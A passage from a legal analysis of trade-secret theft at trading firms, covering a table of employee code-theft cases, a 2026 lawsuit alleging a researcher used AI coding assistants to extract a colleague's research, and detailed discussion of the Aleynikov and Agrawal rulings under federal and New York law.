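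| Citadel | Copied 2010–11 | Pu, engineer, with his colleague Sahil Uppal | Alpha data and test files | Personal drives, after getting around disabled ports | Over 9 months | Pu: 3 years' prison, later halved. Uppal: 3 years' probation |
| Flow Traders | Charged 2013 | Jason Vuu and Glen Cressman, traders, and Vuu's friend Simon Lu | Strategies, valuation algorithms and source code | Work email | At most 8 months for Cressman | Not-guilty pleas by June 2014; final result unconfirmed |
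| WH Trading | Copied 2013–14 | David Newman, trader | All code and trading software | USB drives | Apparently 5 months or more | A year and a day in prison; $100,000 fine |
| Two Sigma | Charged 2014 | Kang Gao, analyst | Trading models | Unauthorized copying | Before his exit interview | Guilty plea; 10 months expected, final sentence unconfirmed |
| G-Research | Arrested 2014 | Ke Xu, analyst | Trading algorithms | Hacking into restricted systems | By about a week after he resigned | 4 years' prison, then 18 months for breaching a court order |
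| KCG | Charged 2017 | Zhengquan Zhang, supervising engineer | Code for models and platforms | Malware | Unconfirmed | Final result unconfirmed |
| Susquehanna | Charged 2017 | Dmitry Sazonov, engineer | Trading platform code | Code hidden in draft emails | At most about 10 weeks | No prison; repayment of investigation costs |

Greater effort did not reliably delay detection. Pu got the Tradeworx code with almost no effort, and the firm apparently didn't notice for seventeen months. Sazonov took elaborate precautions but failed within weeks.

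### The dispute over AI assistants at Cubist

A lawsuit that became public in November 2026 concerns a different way of collecting a firm's research. Cubist Systematic Strategies, the quantitative trading unit of the hedge fund Point72, sued a former researcher, Xin Jin, in a Connecticut court. Jin, who had joined in 2019, told the firm on September 16, 2026, that he had accepted an offer from a rival. Cubist fired him for cause two days later.

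Cubist alleges that between February 28 and May 31 Jin made 4,117 queries in 2,416 sessions with the AI coding assistants Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Nearly half were outside normal working hours or at weekends. More than sixty prompts, on eight days, were allegedly aimed at cataloguing and extracting a colleague's research. The filing also alleges that Jin had an AI assistant condense the research into "textbook-style chapters for portability", with an eighteen-month study plan for recreating it (quoted in Butcher, 2026, *Point72 hired this quant on $400k. He says it's withholding $30m+*). Cubist says he meant to study the chapters during his paid leave. His non-compete agreement keeps him from starting the new job until June 2028, so he would have had time to complete the plan first.

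Jin denies misusing confidential information or removing any of the AI output. He filed an affidavit and a legal memorandum the day after the first reports, and Butcher (2026) summarized both filings in *The cautionary tale of the hedge fund quant and the $30m*. Jin said that reading, reviewing and improving the team's code and research "was my job", and that he had to understand every model the team used or was developing. He also said that AI agents had written many of the queries. Cubist had accused him of repeatedly deleting his prompt history and output folders, and he replied that he was clearing out errors and unhelpful answers.

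The totals are weak evidence for Cubist. They average about 44 queries and 26 sessions a day for three months, or fewer than two queries per session. One person could hardly have kept that up by hand, which fits Jin's claim about agents. But agents work on somebody's instructions, so his claim does not explain the purpose of the work. The sixty-odd prompts matter more, though they are only about 1.5% of the total, because Cubist can show the court their contents.

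If Cubist's description of the study plan is accurate, Jin would find the plan harder to explain as part of his job. Cubist says the contents of Jin's personal devices confirm its account. Jin says forensic specialists have copied every relevant device and account, with Cubist's participation. The court should therefore be able to establish whether the chapters left the firm.

Jin also claims that Cubist is withholding more than $30 million from him, including over $20 million in shares that he says he had to buy with his bonuses. He says Cubist seems to consider the money forfeited because it fired him for cause. Both sides therefore have a large financial interest in whether the firing was justified. Cubist says his claims have no merit. No court had ruled on either side's claims when Hedgeweek's *Point72 quant claims $30m withheld amid AI code theft dispute* appeared on November 12.

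If Cubist is right, Jin needed little effort, because an AI assistant with access to a colleague's files can explain them in writing within minutes. Cubist monitors employees' prompts and the answers, so it had a record. But it fired Jin only after he had given notice, more than three months after the last listed query. Either nobody had recognized the prompts as suspicious or the firm had chosen to wait.

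### What the cases have in common

Most of these people were planning to leave. Gao and Xu had jobs waiting at other firms, Newman had founded his own, and prosecutors alleged that Vuu and Lu wanted to do the same. Pu hoped to start a fund, and there is no sign that he offered Citadel the code he had brought from Tradeworx. Zhang and Sazonov are partial exceptions, since they feared losing their jobs. They may have seen taking code as insurance, though Zhang never explained his reasons.

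The employees all had some legitimate access to their firms' systems, but the extent varied. Zhang managed the code he allegedly took. Pu could read Citadel's alpha data but had to get around a control to remove it, and Xu broke into material he was not supposed to see. Narrower permissions would not have changed Zhang's access, and they did not stop Xu.

Concealment is common too. Pu encrypted his computer and then disposed of his drives, Xu deleted documents, and Sazonov disguised code as ordinary correspondence. The men at Flow Traders allegedly sent their emails from their own work accounts, which would have done little to hide them. Prosecutors have reason to stress any concealment they find, because it helps show that a defendant knew he was doing wrong.

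### What firms changed

Firms seldom publish their controls, and a description would help anyone trying to get around them. But the cases show how controls differed between firms at different dates. In 2009, Société Générale blocked staff from copying code to disks but not from printing it. In 2010, Citadel had disabled ports and was monitoring its network. By 2026, Cubist was also recording what employees asked AI assistants.

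These are different firms, so the comparison cannot show that any one of them learned from a theft. Firms also did not tighten their controls at the same time. Newman copied data onto USB drives at WH Trading three years after Pu had found the USB ports at Citadel disabled.

Firms differed more sharply in how they handled departures. In 2010 Tradeworx relied on Pu's promise to leave the code behind. In 2014 Two Sigma was working with investigators before Gao had left the building, and in 2026 Cubist dismissed Jin within two days of his notice and took part in a forensic examination of his devices. Such checks come too late to prevent copying, but they may help a firm recover the files before a rival can use them.

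Employers also turned to criminal law more often. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street techs take secrets to next job at their peril* reported in July 2014 that such disputes used to end up in contract litigation. By then the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance Jr., had made intellectual property theft from financial firms a priority. His office's *DA Vance Announces Indictment of Former Traders and Associate* linked the Flow Traders indictment to an intellectual property conference the office had held and to proposals for reforming the law. A cluster of New York cases in 2013 and 2014 may therefore reflect a change in prosecution more than an increase in theft.

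### Thefts that nobody noticed

Counting Goldman, Société Générale and the firms in the table, ten firms discovered or alleged a theft. Court records don't show how many other thefts went undetected, which depends on the share that firms detect. Ten known cases would imply about ten unknown ones if firms detect half of all thefts, but about 990 if they detect one in a hundred.

Before a theft becomes public, the firm must also notice it, decide that pursuing it is worth the publicity, and either persuade a prosecutor to act or pay for its own case. A small firm may lack the staff to investigate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Citadel spent more than $750,000 on outside lawyers and computer specialists in less than four weeks. A firm that settles quietly with a former employee or changes its strategy may leave no public trace.

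The known cases are probably unrepresentative in other ways. Firms examine departing employees more closely than those who stay, so they are more likely to catch people leaving for a rival. Bulk copying leaves more evidence than copying a few files, and a memorized formula leaves no record on a computer. The measured delays before discovery are probably shorter than those for thefts in general, because a theft that a firm will discover in ten years is not yet counted.

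Pu's first theft, from Tradeworx, is the best evidence that some thefts go unnoticed. He took the whole source code of a trading strategy, and this was discovered because he later stole from Citadel and a diver recovered his drives. If he had stopped after the first theft, he might never have been charged. Citadel told the sentencing judge that trade-secret theft is inherently difficult to detect and prove. It had reason to stress the danger because it wanted a severe sentence, but Tradeworx's experience supports the claim.

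One successful removal shows that a route was open at that firm. To learn how often such attempts succeed, firms would have to run their own tests, for instance by asking trusted staff to try to remove harmless marked files and counting how many attempts the security team catches.

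## Whether a copy of code is a tangible thing

In late 2010, federal juries convicted Aleynikov and Agrawal under the National Stolen Property Act (NSPA), which covers stolen goods that cross a state or national border. Both banks still had their code, but Agrawal had carried home thousands of sheets of Société Générale's paper, while Aleynikov had uploaded Goldman's code without removing any physical object from the building. Because of this difference, the federal appeals court in New York reversed Aleynikov's NSPA conviction and upheld Agrawal's. New York State then prosecuted Aleynikov under a law about "tangible" copies, and its judges disagreed for six years about what that word means.

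### What the federal court decided in 2012

Before the trial, Cote had refused to dismiss the NSPA charge. She accepted that source code is intangible, but held that Goldman's was still "goods" because it contained secrets that any firm starting a high-frequency trading business would value. The appeals court heard the case on February 16, 2012, reversed the conviction the next day, and published its reasons in April. The judges did not review the facts. They decided that Aleynikov would not have committed this crime even if he had done everything the indictment alleged.

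Jacobs reasoned that source code could only belong among the goods, wares and merchandise the Act lists, and that those words mean physical things. Because the Act also requires that the thing a defendant moves across a border be "the same" thing that was stolen, he concluded that it must already have been a physical good at the time of the theft. Aleynikov sent the code over a network and took no disc, drive or paper from Goldman, so the code was intangible when he stole it. Aleynikov did carry some of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive, but these were his own, and Jacobs reasoned that storing intangible property on an object afterwards does not turn it into a stolen good.

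The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is less obvious that goods must be physical, since companies sell software by download every day. Jacobs himself quoted an older definition of the Act's words as property "ordinarily a subject of commerce", which downloaded software seems to meet. He relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, but even more on earlier cases.

### The earlier cases

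The oldest was *United States v. Bottone*, which Judge Henry Friendly decided for the same court in 1966. The defendants had taken papers describing how to make antibiotics and a steroid from a drug manufacturer, photocopied them at home and put the originals back. Only the photocopies, which the manufacturer had never owned, crossed state lines. Friendly still upheld the convictions, reasoning that the defendants had stolen physical papers and that photocopying them was no excuse. But he added that a court would be "hard pressed" to find stolen goods if nobody had taken an object. The Act would presumably not cover a thief who memorized a secret formula and wrote it down only after crossing the border.

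Jacobs thought Friendly had already gone as far as the Act allowed. The photocopies counted as stolen goods because the thieves had first taken the manufacturer's papers. A prosecutor could argue that the upload was likewise a clever step between the theft and the border, but Aleynikov had not first taken any physical object.

In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Dowling, who had shipped bootleg records across state lines. The records were physical objects, and nobody had stolen them or the materials in them, but Dowling had no right to distribute the music. The Court held that a person who infringes a copyright does not take physical control of it or wholly deprive the owner of its use. It also read the words "the same" to require a physical identity between the items stolen and the items moved. This reading is the source of that step in Jacobs's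 argument.

The comparison with trade secrets is imperfect. The Court in *Dowling* was also influenced by the Copyright Act, in which Congress had set carefully graded criminal penalties for infringement, and it saw no need to apply a blunter law as well. Jacobs acknowledged this in a footnote but thought the Court's main reason was that a copyright is intangible.

Other federal appeals courts had already extended this reasoning from music to information. *United States v. Brown* (1991) had facts very like Aleynikov's. Prosecutors accused a man of taking a computer program, including source code, from his employer and moving it across state lines. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the charge because a program is intangible even when written on a page. *United States v. Stafford* (1998) concerned numerical codes that truckers used to collect money transfers at truck stops. Prosecutors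 had charged the defendant with transferring the codes, not any paper that carried them, and the Seventh Circuit held that sequences of digits are information, not goods. In *United States v. Martin* (2000), the First Circuit agreed that the Act excludes purely intangible information, but added that it applies when the thief takes a tangible item, even one that would be worthless without the information.

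The prosecutors' best answer to these cases was a 1988 amendment. The Act had originally applied to people who "transport" stolen property, and Congress added "transmit" and "transfer". The government argued that the new verbs showed Congress intended to cover stolen property in non-physical form. Jacobs replied that Congress had wanted to make clear that the Act covers electronic transfers of money. Money can be intangible, but the Act lists it separately from goods, so the new verbs could apply to money without changing what "goods" means.

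### Why Agrawal's printouts were goods

Agrawal relied on the 2012 ruling in his appeal, arguing that he too was accused of stealing computer code and that code is intangible. Raggi rejected the argument in August 2013, writing that it "makes all the difference" that Agrawal had taken the code on paper.

Raggi relied on *Bottone*, in which Friendly had treated it as settled that a person steals goods when he removes documents made in the company's office with its paper and equipment. Agrawal had used the bank's printer and paper, so the printouts belonged to the bank even though he had made them. Nearly all their value came from the code, but the Supreme Court had said in *Dowling* that this does not matter if the stolen item is physical. But if Agrawal had taken the code electronically and printed it at home, she wrote, he would not have moved a stolen good.

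The indictment mentioned "computer code" but not paper. A similar omission had helped the defendant in *Stafford*, but Agrawal had not objected at trial, and he could hardly claim surprise because he had admitted making the printouts.

He also argued that the code could not be "goods" because no market for it existed. The court had once held that stolen FBI documents fell outside the Act because people do not ordinarily buy and sell them. Raggi answered that an illegal market is enough, and that the jury had evidence of one. Thuillier, the bank's programmer, had testified that a financial institution bought a hedge fund to get its high-frequency trading system. Tower had also offered Agrawal a job with a share of the profits from a copied system, which looked to her like an offer to buy the code by hiring the man who had it. One company sale and one job offer are thin evidence of what people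 "ordinarily" trade, but an appeals court must uphold a verdict if any reasonable jury could have reached it.

Judge Rosemary Pooler sat on both panels. She dissented from the rest of Raggi's decision but agreed about the paper.

### New York's law on copies

According to Fahey, *Bottone* also prompted New York's 1967 law, section 165.07, although the federal court had upheld the convictions of the thieves, who had made photocopies. The law covers a "tangible reproduction or representation" of secret scientific material made by "writing, photographing, drawing, mechanically or electronically reproducing or recording" it.

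The federal crime is moving a stolen thing, whereas the state crime, under section 165.07, is making a copy, whether or not the original is moved or the copy crosses a border. Prosecutors seldom used the state law. According to Courthouse News, a judge who searched for earlier cases in 2015 found only three reported decisions on the validity of a conviction under it.

### The New York prosecution

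The Manhattan district attorney charged Aleynikov on July 31, 2012, less than four months after Jacobs published his opinion, and obtained an indictment in September. Two counts under section 165.07 concerned uploads on June 1 and June 5, 2009. A third count was for unlawful duplication of computer-related material, an offense the legislature created in 1986.

Zweibel, the judge who handled the case before trial, let the charges stand but excluded much of the evidence. In June 2014 he ruled that the FBI had arrested Aleynikov unlawfully, because the arresting agent, Michael McSwain, had made an unreasonable mistake of law in believing that the NSPA covered intangible code. Zweibel suppressed the laptop and flash drive that agents had seized at Newark airport. He also suppressed the computers from Aleynikov's home. Aleynikov's wife had agreed to the search of the home, but federal prosecutors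 had wrongly passed the computers to the district attorney after Aleynikov won his appeal.

That December the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Heien v. North Carolina* that a reasonable mistake of law can justify a seizure. The prosecutors asked Zweibel to reconsider, but he refused in March 2015. Even the prosecutors now conceded that the NSPA had clearly excluded intangible property for years, and he wrote that the most cursory research would have shown it. This was hard on McSwain, because Cote, a federal judge with full briefing from both sides, had made the same mistake fourteen months after the arrest.

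The trial began in April 2015. The prosecutors did not have Aleynikov's own devices, so they relied on Goldman's records, his later statement to the FBI and the German server. A German police officer told the jury that his colleagues had removed the server's hard drives. McSwain testified that stored code takes up space on a drive. Navin Kumar, the author of the Order Book Builder, said that files are physically present on a disc and that anyone can see whether a CD has data on it. He also said that source code itself has no physical form.

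The jury deliberated for eight days and sent the judge, Daniel Conviser, twenty-three notes. In one, the jurors asked, "Is computer data tangible?" Conviser told them they had to decide this themselves and read them three dictionary definitions, the last of which was "capable of being understood by the mind". He later admitted that he should have left that one out. During the deliberations he excused two jurors, with the consent of both sides. The remaining ten convicted Aleynikov for the June 5 upload, could not agree about June 1, and acquitted him of unlawful duplication.

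In July Conviser threw out the conviction. He found too little evidence of the required intent and no evidence of a tangible copy. He reasoned that every reproduction exists in some physical medium, so the word "tangible" would add nothing if a copy on a hard drive qualified, and judges should assume that legislators include each word for a purpose. He asked what an intangible electronic reproduction would have looked like in 1967, when fax machines and photocopiers produced paper. Legislators might have cared about paper because it was better proof of copying than a fleeting transmission and more useful to a thief. Conviser accepted that neither reason still holds.

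A state appeals court unanimously restored the verdict in January 2017. Justice Richter wrote that the law requires a tangible copy but does not specify the medium. Under Conviser's reasoning, a programmer could take the code out of Goldman on a compact disc and escape punishment because the copy was not on paper.

New York's highest court agreed with her 7–0 in May 2018. Aleynikov's lawyer, Kevin Marino, had argued that "tangible" means something a person can touch. Fahey found that this test fails even for a printed page, because ink on paper is no easier to touch than code on a drive. He preferred another dictionary definition, "having physical form". Witnesses had shown that storing code physically changes the drive, and the law expressly covers electronic recording. He added that it would be absurd to punish someone for a photograph on film but not for the same photograph on a hard drive.

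Fahey answered Conviser's point that "tangible" would be a useless word by arguing that it makes clear that a person with a photographic memory commits no crime by reproducing code in his head. When the case came back to Conviser that August, he declined to set the verdict aside again but said he still disagreed. Memorizing is not writing, photographing or any of the other methods the law lists, so the law would exclude it even without the word "tangible". Fahey had conceded this and claimed only that the word adds emphasis. Conviser is right that the word then adds very little. But on his reading, a law that expressly covers electronic recording would not cover a recording on a hard drive, which is harder to accept than one redundant word.

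### Whether the two courts disagree

Jacobs held that Aleynikov stole something intangible, and Fahey held that he made a tangible copy of it. Jacobs was looking for a physical thing that Aleynikov had taken from Goldman, whereas Fahey needed only the copy to have physical form. *Court Applies Pre-Digital Age Law to Digital Age Technology*, by the lawyers Russell and Neuner (2018), describes the state case as deciding whether intellectual property becomes tangible when somebody saves it to a hard drive. That description makes the courts seem to have given opposite answers, but Fahey did not need the code itself to become tangible.

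On June 5, Aleynikov uploaded a copy of the Order Book Builder to a hard drive in Germany, while the original stayed at Goldman. Recording the copy physically changed the drive, which is all that New York's law requires. But the drive had never belonged to Goldman, and no object travelled from Goldman to Germany, so Goldman lost a secret but no goods.

Conviser objected that this account interprets the federal judges too generously. According to Fahey, they had found the code intangible at the time of the theft, before it reached the German server. But Jacobs also wrote that the code was "embodied in a purely intangible format", and Raggi wrote that it remained intangible on its way to the server and then to Aleynikov's own computer, so they seem to have considered the copy intangible as well as the original.

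Conviser's reading of those sentences is better, but the federal result did not depend on them. Dowling's records were tangible, yet the NSPA did not cover them because nobody had stolen them. For the same reason, it would not have covered the German hard drive even if Jacobs had called the drive tangible. The two decisions are therefore compatible, although the judges' descriptions of the same copy cannot both be right.

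### Hard cases

The table shows how both rules apply to different ways of taking the same secret code. In each hypothetical case, the code is worth more than $5,000, and the engineer takes it from New York to another state with the intent each law requires.

| What the engineer does | Federal crime under the NSPA? | State crime under section 165.07? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizes a formula and never writes it down | No | No |
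| Memorizes a formula and writes it out later | No, if he writes it after crossing the border | Probably, if he writes it in New York |
| Photographs the code on a screen with his own phone | Probably not | Yes |
| Copies it to his own memory stick | Probably not | Yes |
| Copies it to the firm's memory stick and takes that | Probably, but undecided | Yes |
| Prints it on the firm's paper and takes that | Yes | Yes |
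| Uploads it to an outside server | No | Yes |

Jacobs expressly left open whether taking code on a memory stick owned by the firm would count, because nobody had accused Aleynikov of doing so. The reasoning in *Martin* suggests that it would, since the stick is tangible and its low value does not matter. Adam Schlesinger, a former Goldman vice president, testified that a drive big enough for the whole trading platform would have cost between $4 and a few hundred dollars in 2009, and that copying everything would have taken less than half an hour. Whether an engineer committed a federal crime might thus have depended on whether the drive he used belonged to Goldman or to him.

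Copying code onto the engineer's own memory stick falls outside the Act if, as Jacobs wrote, the thief must take a physical thing that belonged to the firm. Raggi's opinion leaves a little more doubt. She stressed that the bank owned Agrawal's paper, but also that the code was in a tangible form when he carried it out of the office. Both were true of the printouts, so she did not have to choose between them, as she would have if Agrawal had printed the code on his own paper.

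New York's rule gives more consistent answers because it does not matter who owns the medium. The rule is harder to apply when it is unclear what counts as a copy, and the judges tested such cases at the hearing in March 2018. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Oral Argument Transcript* (2018), Judge Jenny Rivera asked about a few lines of code on a projected slide. Marino said that the slide was intangible on the screen and would become tangible once printed. He had argued that computer data is intangible because nobody can perceive it without a machine, and Judge Rowan Wilson asked how that differed from needing a magnifying glass to read a printout in tiny type. Marino replied that he could read the page if he held it close enough, and Wilson told him that he could not.

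Under Fahey's test, the tiny print is clearly tangible because it has physical form whether or not anyone can read it. He did not rule on the slide. In an earlier case about images on a computer, the same court had linked tangibility to permanent storage on a drive and the ability to open the file later. By that standard, an image that disappears when the projector is turned off would probably not be tangible, but the file used to project it would be.

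Neither rule covers memorizing code. Elizabeth Roper, who argued for the district attorney, agreed that it would not break the state law, though it might lead to a civil suit for breach of a confidentiality agreement. This exception matters more for short formulas than for long programs, since nobody could have memorized the 500,000 lines that Aleynikov uploaded, but a good engineer can remember how a trading signal works. He might still commit the state crime later by writing the formula down in New York for his next employer. No court has ruled on such a case, and a prosecutor would first have to show that the formula was the firm's secret and not part of the engineer's own skill.

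### Whether the medium should matter

Raggi conceded that there may be little moral difference between Agrawal and Aleynikov. Richter called it "incongruous" that a defendant might escape because he made a digital copy instead of a paper one. The firm loses its secret either way, and a digital copy usually does the firm more harm, since a rival can search and run uploaded code but would have to retype or scan a printout. Jacobs accepted that code worth stealing will nearly always be worth far more than the object that holds it. If the law is meant to protect what is valuable, it should not matter whether the code was copied onto paper.

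Jacobs answered that federal crimes exist only as Congress has written them, and that judges should not "stretch or update" plain words to suit the digital age. One reason is that people need fair warning of what counts as a crime. Aleynikov surely knew he was breaking Goldman's rules, because he tried to erase the evidence, but Jacobs thought he could not have known that these federal criminal laws applied to him.

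A wider reading of "goods" would also have affected people outside trading. If the word covered valuable information, an employee who emailed a confidential report to himself in another state might be moving stolen property. Congress may want to punish some of these people, but it would need to decide which ones.

Judges have more freedom to change law that they made themselves. In 2007 New York's highest court let an insurance agent sue for conversion, the civil wrong of taking control of another's property, after his company took back the computers it had leased to him with his customer data on them. Conversion had traditionally required a physical object, but the court wrote that the law had to keep pace with the widespread use of computers. Marino reminded the same court that it could not update a crime in this way. Fahey replied that he did not need to, because the legislators of 1967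 had already included electronic copying.

The state courts' answer fits the wording of the law, since "electronically reproducing" describes an upload far better than "goods" does. That difference explains why New York could convict where the federal court could not. The state courts were less convincing on the rule of lenity. Under that rule, a judge who finds two plausible readings of a criminal law must choose the one that favors the defendant. Conviser pointed out that neither appeals court mentioned the rule. He thought the views of the five federal judges who had called this upload intangible were at least plausible. Those judges were interpreting a different law, so their opinions do not settle what "tangible reproduction" means. But Conviser based his own reading on the words of the state law, and the higher courts should have explained why it was not even plausible.

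Legislators could end the argument by naming the conduct they want to punish. Roper told the judges that Aleynikov's conduct should count as first-degree grand larceny, a much more serious felony, and that a task force on white-collar crime had proposed changes that would allow this. The state legislature had not adopted those changes by August 2018.

Congress had tried to close the gap in federal law long before Aleynikov joined Goldman. Judge Guido Calabresi, who agreed with Jacobs about the NSPA, noted in a separate opinion that Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) in 1996, after *Dowling* and *Brown* had shown that the NSPA did not protect intellectual property. The House committee's report on the bill cited *Brown*. The EEA covers secrets whether they are on paper or on a server, but the court reversed Aleynikov's conviction under that law too, because Goldman had never meant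 to sell its trading system.

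## Whether a system kept in-house belongs to commerce

Aleynikov's argument against his conviction under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) rested on the wording of section 1832. In 2009 the section covered a secret only if it was "related to or included in" a product, and that product also had to be "produced for or placed in" commerce between states or with other countries. Goldman used its system to trade on exchanges but never offered it for sale, so the judges had to decide whether it met that test.

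### Why the trial judge thought it did

Aleynikov raised the point in July 2010, before his trial, when he asked Cote to dismiss the indictment. He argued that a "product" must be a tangible item that a company distributes to the public, and must itself move in commerce. He and the prosecutors agreed that the trade secret was the source code and the product was the trading system, which became important three years later.

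Cote rejected his argument. Ordinary dictionaries define a product as the result of work or thought, and she found that the legal dictionary he preferred had taken its narrower definition from the law on defective goods. The only difference she saw between Goldman's system and a program like Microsoft Windows was that Goldman did not intend at the time to sell or license its system. She also held that the firm had "produced" the system "for" commerce, because it had bought and developed the programs solely to trade on markets such as the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ.

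Cote still had to explain why section 1832 contained the product clause when section 1831, on theft for foreign governments, did not. She reasoned that Congress needed a constitutional basis for the law. Congress has no general power to punish theft, but it may regulate commerce between the states and with other countries. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools and suggested that an express link to commerce might have saved it. Congress passed the EEA the following year. On this account, the product clause supplied the link for section 1832, while section 1831 did not need one because it dealt with foreign governments. A Justice Department manual described the clause similarly.

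She found support in the committee reports. The House committee was worried about employees who leave and use their knowledge of "specific products or processes" to build something similar for a new employer, which describes Aleynikov well. The Senate committee gave the example of an employee who had sent out the source code of a firm that wrote software for NASA projects. That example counts against Aleynikov's claim that the law covered only consumer goods. But since the firm was supplying software to a customer, the example doesn't show that Congress meant to protect software that never leaves its owner.

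### Why the appeals court disagreed

Jacobs also started from the difference between the two sections, but drew the opposite conclusion. When Congress puts words into one section of a law and leaves them out of a parallel one, courts presume that it did so on purpose. The original Senate bill had covered any theft of "proprietary economic information" worth at least $100,000, and declared that such information touches every part of interstate commerce. The product clause came from the House bill, and Jacobs concluded that Congress had chosen it as a limit. Cote had read the same history and found no sign that Congress wanted to narrow the law by choosing the House version. Both judges had little evidence of what Congress intended, because nobody in Congress had explained the clause on the record.

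Jacobs then read "produced for" and "placed in" as stages in a product's life. A product that has reached the market has been placed in commerce, and one that a company is still preparing for the market is being produced for it. Including both phrases made sense to him because a law that covered only products already on sale would leave out prototypes, which are especially attractive to spies. His reading was broader than Aleynikov's because it also protected unsold products that somebody meant to sell.

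Jacobs objected that Cote's reading made "placed in" redundant. If a product is "produced for" commerce whenever its purpose is to take part in commerce, he reasoned, then everything a company sells already qualifies. This objection is weaker than it looks, because "placed in" would still be needed to cover a program that a firm wrote for its own scientific research and decided years later to sell. Jacobs's own reading also has some overlap, because in ordinary English a program already on sale was still produced for sale. He avoids this only by limiting "produced for" to products that have not yet reached the market.

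The prosecutors further weakened their own case at the oral argument. They could not name a single product that affects interstate commerce but that their reading of the clause would exclude. The only excluded secret they had suggested was a training manual for stockbrokers, and only because a broker is a person, not a product. If the clause was a limit, it had to exclude something. Cote's reading can answer this objection only if the clause was never meant to exclude much.

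Jacobs also cites *Lopez*, but for a different purpose. When Congress wants to use its full power over commerce, it usually writes that a law covers activity "affecting" commerce, and the Supreme Court reads phrases such as "in commerce" more narrowly. Congress wrote the EEA only a year after *Lopez* had drawn attention to such wording, so Jacobs thought the absence of the broad phrase was significant. The two judges' points about *Lopez* are compatible, since Congress may have added the clause because it needed a link to commerce and still have chosen a narrower link than the Constitution required.

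Jacobs added that even if Cote's reading was possible, the law would be ambiguous, and under the rule of lenity courts had to resolve the doubt in Aleynikov's favor. Cote had refused to apply that rule because she thought it was a last resort for cases in which a "grievous ambiguity" remains after a judge has studied a law's text, history and purpose, and she found no such ambiguity. The appeals court's reversal makes her confidence look misplaced, although she was right that a defendant cannot invoke lenity merely by thinking of a narrower reading.

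### A secret too valuable to sell

Suppose two firms write equally good trading software. One sells copies to other traders, and the other keeps its software to itself because the profits would disappear if rivals had it. Under the 2012 ruling, an engineer could be guilty under section 1832 of copying the first firm's secret code but not the second's, at least if the software was the product in question. Yet the second firm loses more from the theft and has taken more care to prevent it. Jacobs used Goldman's secrecy and its refusal to license its system to show that the system was outside the law.

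The ruling did not exclude every secret that a company uses only internally. Jacobs wrote that Goldman's system was not designed to enter commerce "or to make something that does". A drug company's secret manufacturing process would presumably still qualify, because the company sells the drug. A trading system earns profits without making anything its owner sells, so the gap was widest for businesses like trading.

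In *U.S. v. Aleynikov*, a comment on the ruling, Thomas Field criticized the court for treating Goldman's system as a product without explaining why. He thought "process" would have been more accurate. Aleynikov had argued that the system was not a product, but Jacobs did not need to decide this once he had found that it was neither produced for commerce nor placed in it.

Judge Calabresi reluctantly agreed with the result in a separate opinion. He said that judges should consider both a law's words and the "mischief" it was meant to cure, citing English cases going back to 1584. The mischief here was the gap that the NSPA had left, and he found it hard to believe that Congress "actually meant to exempt" what Aleynikov had done. But he accepted that Jacobs's analysis of the text was strong and that the rule of lenity applied. He hoped Congress would return to the subject and say clearly what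 it had meant to make criminal.

### How Agrawal's conviction survived

Société Générale did not sell its trading systems either. In June 2012, two months after Jacobs's opinion, Agrawal argued before the same appeals court that his conviction under section 1832 had to be reversed for the same reason.

Agrawal had not made this argument at his trial. An appeals court usually reviews such a legal question afresh, but if the defendant did not raise it before the trial judge, the court looks only for "plain error". The defendant must then show that there was an error, that it was obvious, that it affected his substantial rights (which normally means it affected the outcome), and that it seriously harmed the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings. Even then, the court may decline to correct it. Judges decide whether an error is obvious by the law at the time of the appeal,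 so Agrawal could rely on the 2012 ruling even though it came well after his trial ended.

Hardly anyone discussed the product clause at the trial. Rakoff predicted that the two sides would not seriously dispute it, and they didn't. He told the jurors that the code met the requirement if its purpose was "to effectuate securities trades", some of them in interstate or foreign commerce. In closing, the prosecutor reminded the jurors that they had not heard much about this requirement and said that the system traded stocks and futures on exchanges in different places, while the defense said nothing about the requirement.

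Raggi, writing for herself and Judge Gerard Lynch, held that this was sufficient. Everyone in Aleynikov's case had treated the trading system as the product, but she wrote that nobody had called the system a product in Agrawal's, where the product was the securities that the bank traded. Shares listed on a national exchange have plainly been placed in commerce. It did not matter that other companies had issued them, because the law did not require the owner of the secret to make the product.

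The remaining question was whether the code was "related to" the securities. Raggi gave the words their usual broad meaning of having some connection with something. They also had to mean more than "included in", or Congress would not have needed both phrases. The bank's code existed only to trade securities and would have been worthless without a market for them, so she found the connection easy to establish and declined to say how broadly the words might apply in other cases.

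Agrawal replied that the jurors might have treated the system itself as the product, which the 2012 ruling did not allow. Raggi answered that nobody had presented that theory to them. Even if some jurors had thought of it themselves, she added, they could have connected the system with commerce only through the securities it traded, so they must have found that the securities were in commerce too. Her answer is good on whether the securities were in commerce, which nobody doubted, but weaker on what the jurors took the product to be, because Rakoff's instruction let them convict without deciding that.

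### Judge Pooler's dissent

Pooler had joined Jacobs's opinion in 2012, and she thought her colleagues were undoing it. In her view, they were convinced that Agrawal was a thief and so had in effect applied a change that Congress made to the law after the 2012 ruling, even though the change did not cover earlier conduct.

Pooler first objected to the majority's account of the trial. The indictment described the stolen code as code for the bank's "high frequency trading business" and hardly mentioned securities. When the government first defended the conviction on appeal, it argued that the bank had produced its trading system for the purpose of engaging in interstate commerce, the argument that had just failed in Aleynikov's case. It proposed securities as the product only in an extra brief filed after the 2012 ruling. Raggi acknowledged this in a footnote but replied that the court was reviewing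 what the jury had heard, not what prosecutors argued later. Pooler also read Rakoff's instruction differently. She took the trades he mentioned to be the result of using the product, which was still the system.

She also denied that securities could be the product. The bank had developed and guarded its trading systems but had no part in creating the shares it traded. She thought the word "product" would lose its meaning if it could refer to anything that somebody else had made.

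Finally, she thought the connection between the code and the securities was too remote. A secret "included in" a product is part of it, as an ingredient is part of a can of Coke, while a secret "related to" a product, in her reading, concerns something like the specialized machine that makes it. Agrawal's code was part of a system that traded securities that already existed. She could think of no trade secret that would fall outside the law if that connection were enough.

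### Whether the two rulings are consistent

According to Raggi, the 2012 decision established only that the instructions in Aleynikov's trial had let the jury convict on an invalid theory, and it did not address the theory used against Agrawal. She was right about the second point. Jacobs never considered whether shares could be the product, because both sides had told the courts that the product was the trading system.

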